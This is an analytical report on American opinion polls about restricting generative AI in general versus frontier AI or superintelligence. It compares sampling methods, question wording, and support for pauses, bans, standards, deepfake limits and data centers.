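# What public opinion polls show about restricting all generative AI versus frontier AI

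## What the polls ask and who runs them

Some campaigners who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) oppose all generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code, including everyday chatbots and image tools. Others oppose only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the more capable ones that companies are building. Both groups say the public agrees with them.

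Opinion polls offer a partial test of that claim. Most polls on AI do not show whether respondents would back a broad campaign against all generative AI or a narrow one against frontier AI alone. Nearly all of them are also American, so they are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

### Three things a poll can ask about

A pollster can ask about AI in general, about one particular use of it, or about frontier AI. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, asked a general question in June, when it surveyed 3,488 US adults on whether they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Gallup asked about a particular use in *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026). It asked whether a business may put AI-made people or voices in its advertisements if it discloses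 this, and about 62% of adults called that unacceptable. On frontier AI, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control over them.

An answer to one of these questions cannot be used as an answer to another. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is good evidence of this because the same people answered both a general and a specific question. Only 9% said AI does more good than harm, yet 75% accepted businesses using AI, with disclosure, to brainstorm or draft advertisements, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or video. Most of the people who did not say AI does more good than harm therefore accepted at least one commercial use of generative AI.

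Inferring views on frontier AI from questions about AI in general is no safer. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February what type of AI first came to mind. Some form of generative AI was the answer for 42%, made up of 29% who named chatbots, 7% who named images and videos, and 6% who named generative AI or language models. Another 8% named robots or science fiction. Concern about "AI" therefore seems to be largely concern about tools people already know, which could encourage those campaigning to restrict all generative AI. But 49% of the same sample use chatbots and 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 12% must do both. These people may want to get rid of tools they use, but that is not the obvious reading of their answers.

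### Pollsters, panels and sponsors

The pollsters recruit respondents in different ways. Pew and Gallup use probability panels, which are standing groups of people recruited by random sampling. So does the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. YouGov, which polls weekly for *The Economist*, uses an opt-in panel, a standing group of volunteers, and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population (YouGov 2026).

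Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* estimates how much the type of sample affects accuracy. In 2021 the center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, about 5,000 adults each, and compared the results with government data on 28 measures. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of this error seemed to come from people who answer yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 15% of adults under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the probability panels.

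Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left opt-in polls out of a comparison of AI surveys for this reason. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a probability panel. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. Both sides have a stake in the question, since Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey, and Pew runs one of the panels that did well in its own test. In that test, however, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, and the opt-in samples came closer.

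An average error of about 6 points could reverse a close result in an AI poll but not a lopsided one. Estimates for young adults deserve extra caution.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) adds a second complication because it has a stake in the answers. It calls itself a policy and research firm, but it is an advocacy body. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) describes its mission as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need". According to AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it writes its own questions and buys respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in web panels. As evidence that the method works, it cites a 2023 exercise in which YouGov put a set of AIPI's questions to a comparable sample and got similar results. This offers some reassurance about the supplier but little about opt-in panels in general, since YouGov's panel is also opt-in.

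Two other sponsors have positions on policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs. Its poll *AI Principles* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters through web panels in February. Data for Progress is a progressive think tank that runs its own polls.

Sponsorship skews polls mainly through their design. A sponsor chooses the topics, the wording, the arguments respondents read, the answer options and the order of the questions, and can also decide which results to publicise. AIPI asked respondents about a statement that combined the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with a call for Congress to ensure that this risk is addressed. The statement received 84% agreement, but someone who doubts the risk and would still like Congress to look into it had no accurate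 answer to choose. Question order may also matter. AIPI asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI only after a series of questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. It found that 56% were more concerned, close to Pew's 52%, so either the order had little effect or other differences between the two surveys offset it.

A sponsor that publishes the full wording and totals of its poll, as AIPI does, cannot easily distort the count. Readers can judge each question separately, and other pollsters can repeat it. It therefore makes sense to read the question in an advocate's poll before looking at the percentage.

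### Question formats

Four formats are common in AI polling. The simplest is the agree/disagree statement, which is prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), measured the bias by reversing statements. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he did not. If people answered on content alone, both versions would yield the same share of believers, apart from chance variation. Across 53 questions in the United States and China, most pairs differed by more than chance would explain, and the original wording sometimes overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points. Hill and Roberts suggest that people may fall back on agreement when they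 do not know how to answer, and many people are in that position on superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks).

Some respondents on opt-in panels agree with whatever they are asked, which adds to the bias toward agreement, though AIPI gives less weight to respondents who fail attention checks. In its June 2026 poll, 82% to 86% agreed with each of three statements about keeping powerful AI under control, all worded so that agreement meant more control. Support ranged from 59% to 71% on its support/oppose questions about federal testing and review, where most respondents first read a case for and a case against. The proposals differ as well as the formats, so the gap does not measure the bias. The bias also could not plausibly account for the whole result. Even if a quarter of all respondents agreed out of habit that companies should not build smarter-than-human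 AI before they can control it, the remaining supporters would still make up 57% of the sample, against 8% who disagreed.

There are also limits to what people will agree with. In a poll for *The Economist* that ended on June 1, 2026, YouGov showed respondents five statements about AI without naming who made them. Of those respondents, 83% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 65% agreed with Google's chief executive that AI will open up new ways of doing things. An AI company and its critics could each cite one of these majorities. But only 22% agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

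Policies are less likely to win support when a support/oppose question includes arguments, because respondents have to weigh a downside. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003. Support for military action in Iraq was 68% when the question mentioned no downside, and 43% when it mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The pollster still chooses which downsides to mention and how vividly to describe them.

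A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated policies. AIPI, for example, asked people to choose between required and voluntary government review of advanced models. Pew's guide recommends offering a choice between alternative statements rather than asking whether people agree or disagree with one. The result depends on which options are paired, though, since people may choose one only because they dislike the other.

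The best way to measure how much question wording matters is a split-sample experiment. The pollster gives different wordings to random groups, so a significant difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording. In 2002, Pew asked half its sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and respondents preferred domestic policy by 52% to 34%. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose the war on terrorism while 33% chose domestic policy. Far more people chose the vivid, specific threat than the general category that includes it. Pollsters asking about AI face a similar choice between "AI" and "AI that evades human control".

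### The general mood

Americans have been wary of AI since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share "more concerned than excited" about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026. The center changed the question's wording after 2021, but the December 2022 survey already used the new wording, so the change doesn't explain the jump to 52%. The share more excited than concerned halved between 2021 and 2026, from 18% to 9%.

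Although that total stayed flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Gallup runs the Bentley-Gallup survey with Bentley University in Massachusetts and interviewed 3,270 adults for it in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

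The type of panel seems to affect how concern varies with age. In AIPI's opt-in poll, concern rises steadily with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those 65 and older. In the probability surveys, young people are at least about as worried as older people. This difference fits what Pew found about opt-in samples and young adults, although AIPI also asked a different question and surveyed only likely voters. Where the two types of panel disagree about young people, the probability panels are more likely to be right.

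Middle answers account for much of the remaining difference between surveys. Many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, as 37% did in Pew's question and 52% did in Gallup's. Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of March 2026 left less room for a middle answer, and 55% chose more harm than good while 34% chose the reverse. Roser compared five probability surveys and found more negative than positive views in all five.

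Pollsters have also asked whether AI is developing too fast. YouGov (2026) reported in May that 71% thought so. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% agreed in AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults, published in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that adults under 30 were more concerned than those 60 or older.

| Source | Dates in 2026 | Panel | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
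|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23 | Probability | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | Opt-in | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | Opt-in | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Labow and Fortune (AP-NORC) | Sept 24–28 | Probability | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

YouGov's two figures are three weeks apart, and concern is unlikely to have dropped by 6 points in that time. The later poll had more people who gave none of the three main answers. Among those who gave one of the three, the share choosing "too fast" was 75% in February, 71% in early May, 74% at the end of May and 65% in September. The questions were not identical, so this is weak evidence that alarm about speed declined during 2026, and no evidence that it grew.

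Campaigners against all generative AI and campaigners against frontier AI alone can both correctly quote the 71%, so these results don't settle their dispute. A person who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of the chatbot at work, a data center down the road or a system that no company has built yet. That person also hasn't said what, if anything, the government should do about it. To tell the two positions apart, pollsters need to ask about a specific system and policy, as in the questions about a pause on advanced AI that they began asking in 2023.

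## Support for pausing frontier AI or banning superintelligence

Most Americans support pausing frontier AI or banning superintelligence when a pollster asks about that policy alone. Far fewer choose a ban when the pollster also offers the option of legally required safety and security measures for advanced AI.

### The pause polls of 2023

Pollsters began asking about a pause after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023. On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", without giving an argument against one. Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, including 41% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed it.

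YouGov then tested whether the one-sided wording had produced this result, in a split-sample experiment on 1,000 adult citizens between April 7 and 11. The original wording got 61% support and 19% opposition. A version that didn't mention the letter got 57% support and 22% opposition, and one that added critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with only about 333 people per wording, a gap of up to about 7 points between two groups could be chance, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

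The original wording also got 8 points less support in the experiment than in the first poll. The drop could have come from the changed question order, from surveying citizens rather than all adults, or from the letter no longer being fresh news. Whatever the cause, opinion on the pause was soft enough for the same wording to get noticeably different results within about a week.

The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a more neutral question later that April. It told 2,444 adults that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and it offered a neutral answer. In response, 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. The neutral option explains part of the lower support, but probably not all of it, because 67% of people who took a side backed the pause, compared with 75% for YouGov's balanced wording and 84% in its first poll.

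Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Regulation was more popular than a pause even in the month after the letter. The group cautioned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions", and that more extreme positions might not appeal to many people.

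Other polls from that year fit this pattern. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group updated until January 2024, includes a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters by AIPI and YouGov. In that poll, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. Requiring developers to demonstrate that advanced models are safe before release had more support, with 65% in favor and 11% opposed, although respondents had read brief arguments about that proposal. The list also includes a March 2023 survey by the polling firm Public First, in which 24% called banning new AI research a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. That ban would have covered all AI research, so the result is weak evidence about support for banning superintelligence alone.

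AIPI asked about superintelligence that September in a YouGov poll of 1,118 voters, and 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent it (Sigal Samuel, *Vox*). In the same poll, voters preferred to focus on powerful unknown threats over weaker known ones by 46% to 22% (AIPI, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*). This is early evidence in favor of campaigning on frontier AI, though almost a third of voters chose neither kind of threat.

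### Safety, speed and superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of a pause often cite a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

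Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so some of the 80% who would accept slower development may have been thinking mainly of their personal data. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults must hold both views. If only American companies paused, the country could lose the lead these people want it to have.

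Support is also higher for keeping AI rules than for adding them. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,700 registered voters that the advocacy group commissioned in September 2025. In it, 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if this slowed progress. Gallup's figure for keeping rules was 23 points higher, though the two samples also differ.

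The most detailed survey on superintelligence came in October 2025 from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

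The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both, and at least 37% did. This makes it hard to tell how many would insist on a pause if they could have strict regulation instead. Some respondents may also have agreed out of habit. Among those who knew least about what AI can do, a pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development.

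In a more informative question, which allowed only one answer, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that development should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. When Bryson Gillette asked the same people about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, 17% said "never". People seem to distinguish between levels of capability, which helps the case for a narrow message. But more than half of those who objected to superhuman AI would allow it once it is proven safe and controllable.

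Bryson Gillette conducted another survey on the subject in late September 2026, polling 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. 61% thought humans would keep little or no control if it were built. The 58% probably includes both people who would never accept superintelligence and people who only object to building it now.

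### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the announcement calls a "corporate death penalty".

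In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

This is the best single result for campaigners who want a ban, since it concerns an actual bill and includes a clear majority of Republicans. But the 68% applies to a package that includes both a temporary pause and a permanent ban. Voters who wanted the pause but not the ban had to accept or reject both, and no one could choose regulation without a pause or a ban. The poll also came out within a week of the announcement, so voters had little time to hear the case against the bill.

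### AIPI's forced choices

AIPI's June 2026 poll did offer regulation as an alternative. It described three policies and presented them two at a time:

- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no requirements of their own, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Mandatory standards:** Companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails against helping to create bioweapons and against evading human control.
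- **A temporary ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until further research proved that they would be safe.

The AI Policy Institute published these results, with the rest of each group unsure:

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
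| Ban or standards | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% | 19% to 66% |

The same voters answered all three questions. The ban had 63% support against no regulation but 21% against standards, so at least 42% of the sample, or two thirds of those who preferred the ban to no regulation, did not choose it over standards. Only 13% of the sample was unsure in the choice between the ban and standards, so at least 29% moved from the ban to standards.

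The 78% for standards probably overstates how firm that support is. Respondents read what each policy would do but no argument that standards might be costly or slow innovation, although the AI Policy Institute's report describes these questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". On the testing and review questions that did include arguments on both sides, support ran from 59% to 71%. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. A better estimate of support for binding rules on frontier AI is therefore about 60% to 70%, which is still a large majority and includes most Republicans.

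### Why support for similar policies ranges from 82% to 21%

The statement that 82% of the same voters accepted, that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, sounds close to the ban that only 21% chose over standards. At least 61% of the sample agreed with the statement and did not choose the ban. The gap is easier to understand beside the other polls:

| Source | What companies could not build | Question format | Alternative on offer | Support |
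|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI, until they can show control | Agree/disagree | None | 82% |
| Common Dreams (Data for Progress), 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently, and advanced AI until a regulator sets rules | Support/oppose | None | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Advanced AI, until it is proven safe | Separate ratings | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Anything more powerful than today's AI, until research proves it safe | Forced choice | No regulation | 63% |
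| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI, permanently | One answer from several | Waiting until it is safe, or fewer limits | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Anything more powerful than today's AI, until research proves it safe | Forced choice | Mandatory standards | 21% |

AIPI's statement concerned AI smarter than humans, while its ban would have stopped even a modest improvement on existing models. A voter could consistently want the next chatbot and oppose superintelligence. The statement was also about what companies "should not" do, whereas the ban would make building such systems illegal and possibly a crime. Question format matters too, since agree/disagree questions are open to acquiescence bias.

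The alternative offered seems to matter most. Support fell by 42 points between AIPI's two questions about the ban, even though the threshold and format stayed the same. Only 19 points separate the control statement's result from the ban's result when the alternative was no regulation. This comparison is rough because the prospect of no rules may have pushed some reluctant voters toward the ban.

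Many voters may also have seen no conflict between their answers. The standards option specifically required guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so someone who opposes smarter-than-human AI without such control could reasonably expect the law to prevent it. In practice, though, the statement would keep companies from building the system until they had shown they could control it, while the standards option would let them build it with safeguards. AIPI did not ask whether people had noticed this difference, or which policy they would prefer if the safeguards did not work.

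### What voters may have meant

AIPI concludes that people supported the ban more because they opposed having no rules than because they wanted prohibition. The poll numbers and the similar pattern in every party favour this interpretation. AIPI found the same thing when it asked about local data centers, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

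A supporter of a ban can reply that the standards option assumes the safeguards would work, which is disputed. If companies could reliably keep powerful AI under control, there would be much less reason to ban it. AIPI's own report includes, among the arguments for regulation, that keeping AI under human control "remains an unsolved problem", but respondents did not read this before choosing.

The ban option did not mention that other countries might continue developing the technology. Voters in the same poll cared about foreign competition, with 71% putting keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. International cooperation, which could ease the problem, was less popular than most of the safety measures. After reading arguments on both sides, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety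 standards and 26% opposed it. Among Republicans, support was 49%.

A split-sample experiment could show how much these omissions matter. A pollster could tell one group that experts disagree about whether the safeguards would work, tell another that foreign developers might ignore an American ban, and ask a third the original question. If the first group favored the ban far more than the third did, AIPI's conclusion would look much weaker. Without such an experiment, the poll shows only that 21% of voters prefer a ban to standards when nobody has told them that either might fail.

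For now, campaigners have stronger evidence of public support for human control of AI than for a ban. AIPI's results on control come from an opt-in panel, where 86% of respondents also agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", without being told how one would work. Labow reports a similar finding from AP-NORC's probability panel in September 2026, where about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. About as many said the same of protecting American workers, a concern that applies to the AI tools employers already use as well as to frontier AI.

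## Support for restricting the AI people already use

Large majorities of Americans want legal limits on particular uses of generative AI, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in campaign advertisements. Far fewer seem to oppose the technology as a whole, though the evidence on this is less direct.

### Opposition to generative AI as such

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked 2,519 adults whether making AI is morally wrong. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5% agreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence", 49.5% disagreed, and 24% did neither. On a second statement, that humanity should not have the power to create AI, 28.9% agreed and 46.2% disagreed. Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements regardless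 of content would tend to inflate agreement with both. In the 2023 Public First survey, which asked about a ban instead of morality, a similar share, 24%, called a ban on new AI research a good idea.

Opposition may have grown since then. The share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026. But an equal rise would bring the Wisconsin figure to only about 35%.

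People who reject the moral objection are not necessarily enthusiastic about AI. Only 35.6% of the Wisconsin sample agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, and 33.8% disagreed.

The moral statements were about AI in general, which the survey illustrated with examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations. Eom and colleagues asked separately about generative AI, and 40.3% put its risk to society in the top two categories of a five-point scale, compared with 48.6% for AI in general. Fewer people also saw large benefits in generative AI (21.7%) than in AI in general (25.5%). Campaigners against all generative AI therefore can't assume that people who worry about AI worry most about generative AI.

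Questions about government policy get more critical answers. In March 2026, more people wanted the government to restrict the use of AI than to promote it, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed online in July 2026 favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

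"Restrict" and "strictly regulate" could mean anything from labels on AI-made pictures to a ban on chatbots, so these majorities may include many people who would oppose a ban. CBS News found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which makes this more likely.

### Deepfakes and AI art

Support for a legal limit is clearest on deepfakes. A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025 gave respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides of each proposal. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 80% of these respondents favored prohibiting deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and 80% favored requiring labels on all publicly shared deepfakes. Support for each proposal was 83% among Republicans and about 80% among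 Democrats. In 2024, support was 84% for the prohibition and 83% for labels.

The survey used opt-in panels, whose usual error is too small to reverse such a large majority. One-sided wording can't explain the result either, because respondents had read the arguments against restrictions.

A ban looks less popular when people have to choose between it and disclosure. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a March telephone survey of 1,397 adults that asked how the federal government should handle AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements. Thirty-eight percent wanted to ban them all, 45% wanted to require disclosure, and 11% wanted no regulation.

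Two differences between the surveys could explain the gap. Maryland's respondents judged the ban and the labels separately, and at least 60% supported both, so their answers don't show which they would choose. The Quinnipiac ban was also broader, covering even an AI-generated picture of a sunset, while the Maryland ban was aimed at fabrications, such as a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Many people may want to ban deceptive uses of generative AI without banning every use.

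Polling on AI art provides less evidence about people's views on the law. When Gallup asked about advertising, most people accepted AI-made text, images or video if its use was disclosed, but rejected AI-made people or voices. AI imitations of humans therefore seem to bother them more than AI-made pictures do.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of adults use chatbots to create or edit images or videos. In the same Pew survey, 21% of adults said that using chatbots helps their creativity and 11% said it hurts. Pew Research Center notes that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

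These answers are about taste and personal experience. A person who dislikes AI art may still think it should be legal, and someone who makes AI images may think companies should have to get artists' consent before training on their work.

### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University recorded the sharpest rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

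People are much less worried about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Most workers would therefore see a campaign about job losses as a warning about other people's jobs.

Many people want the government to respond. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that protecting workers ranked well above promoting technological innovation in AP-NORC's September poll. Only about half of adults called promoting innovation highly important. But "protecting workers" could mean retraining, unemployment benefits or a law against replacing people with software. The poll doesn't show how many people would support such a law, the only one of these policies that would restrict automation itself.

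CBS News found that people who expect AI to reduce jobs are more likely to want the government to restrict it, and suggested that expecting job losses might lead people to support restrictions. But people who already dislike AI may also be more likely to expect job losses.

Some of the worry about AI has little to do with generative AI. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, which a ban on chatbots and image tools would not prevent.

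### Comfort by task

In the March poll by CBS News, people were comfortable with AI proofreading text or searching online, and less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. They seem to object most when a mistake could harm them.

People are much more willing to accept AI when a human supervises it. Quinnipiac University asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human to read the scans, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI.

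Resistance is stronger when AI is used to make decisions about people. Rutgers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% of respondents said AI should not be used at all, and fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without supervision. In hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision.

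Testing such systems is more popular than excluding them. In the Maryland survey, the Program for Public Consultation found that 79% favored requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use. Majorities of 59% to 69% had found the arguments against regulation convincing, but larger majorities had found the arguments for it convincing. The Rutgers survey did not offer testing as an alternative, so some respondents who wanted no AI in these decisions might accept a tested system.

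A ban on all generative AI would also take away chatbots, which about half of adults now use. A third used them in 2024, though Pew worded the question slightly differently that year. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of adults now use chatbots daily, and 38% of employed adults use them for work. Three in ten adults said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said they hurt it.

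People who use AI do not always approve of it, though. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Regular use also seems to do little to reassure people, since 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Many users might welcome stricter rules, but probably fewer would give up the tools.

### Opposition to local data centers

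Polls about data centers are the hardest to interpret. These buildings full of computers run everyday chatbots and train frontier models, so blocking them would limit every kind of AI. But people can oppose a data center because they expect it to raise their electricity bill, without having any view on AI.

Opposition to data centers has already led to bans in more than 50 US counties, nearly all of them short-term, and to at least 88 canceled projects since 2021 (Caltech, 2026).

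Polls consistently find more opposition than support for data centers, with opposition ranging from 46% to 71%. In a March Gallup poll, 71% of people opposed a data center in their area to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). An *Economist*/YouGov poll put opposition at 60% (Draeger 2026, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*). The lowest figure, 46%, is from a poll by the firm Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Data centers still had the least support of the ten kinds of local development in that poll (ITIF 2026, *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*).

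Much of the variation comes from how many people took a side:

| Source | Timing in 2026 | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (Gallup) | March 2–18 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 65% | 24% | 73% |
| Draeger (*Economist*/YouGov) | Reported in June | 60% | 24% | 71% |
| ITIF (Public First) | Released in August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

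Opposition to data centers has also grown quickly. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2025, 65% of voters supported building data centers across the country and 14% were opposed. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% were opposed. Opinion that changed this fast could change again, especially since CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people say they know a lot about data centers.

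### How much of the opposition is about AI

People who oppose data centers often give practical reasons. When Quinnipiac University offered opponents three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. AI was not on the list, so the poll didn't measure how many were thinking of it. In a Pew survey of 10,548 adults that ended in August, 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 50% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs. Both shares had risen by at least 12 percentage points since January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

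The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center offers better evidence because it tracked opinion on data centers and AI together. Its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition rose 12 points between a survey in February and March 2026 and one that ended in July, when it reached 61%. Over the same months, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country held at about 39%, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI held at about 68%. Changes in the sample are unlikely to explain the rise, since the center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents took part in both surveys.

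A worsening view of AI therefore probably didn't cause the rise. But people who already disliked AI could still have contributed to it if they learned during those months what the buildings were for.

In April, Change Research used two versions of a question to test whether mentioning AI affected support for building data centers nationally. When the question mentioned AI, 35% supported construction and 55% opposed it. When it described data centers only as places that store and process data, 37% supported construction and 51% opposed it. Mentioning AI made little difference, although many respondents may have thought of AI without a prompt.

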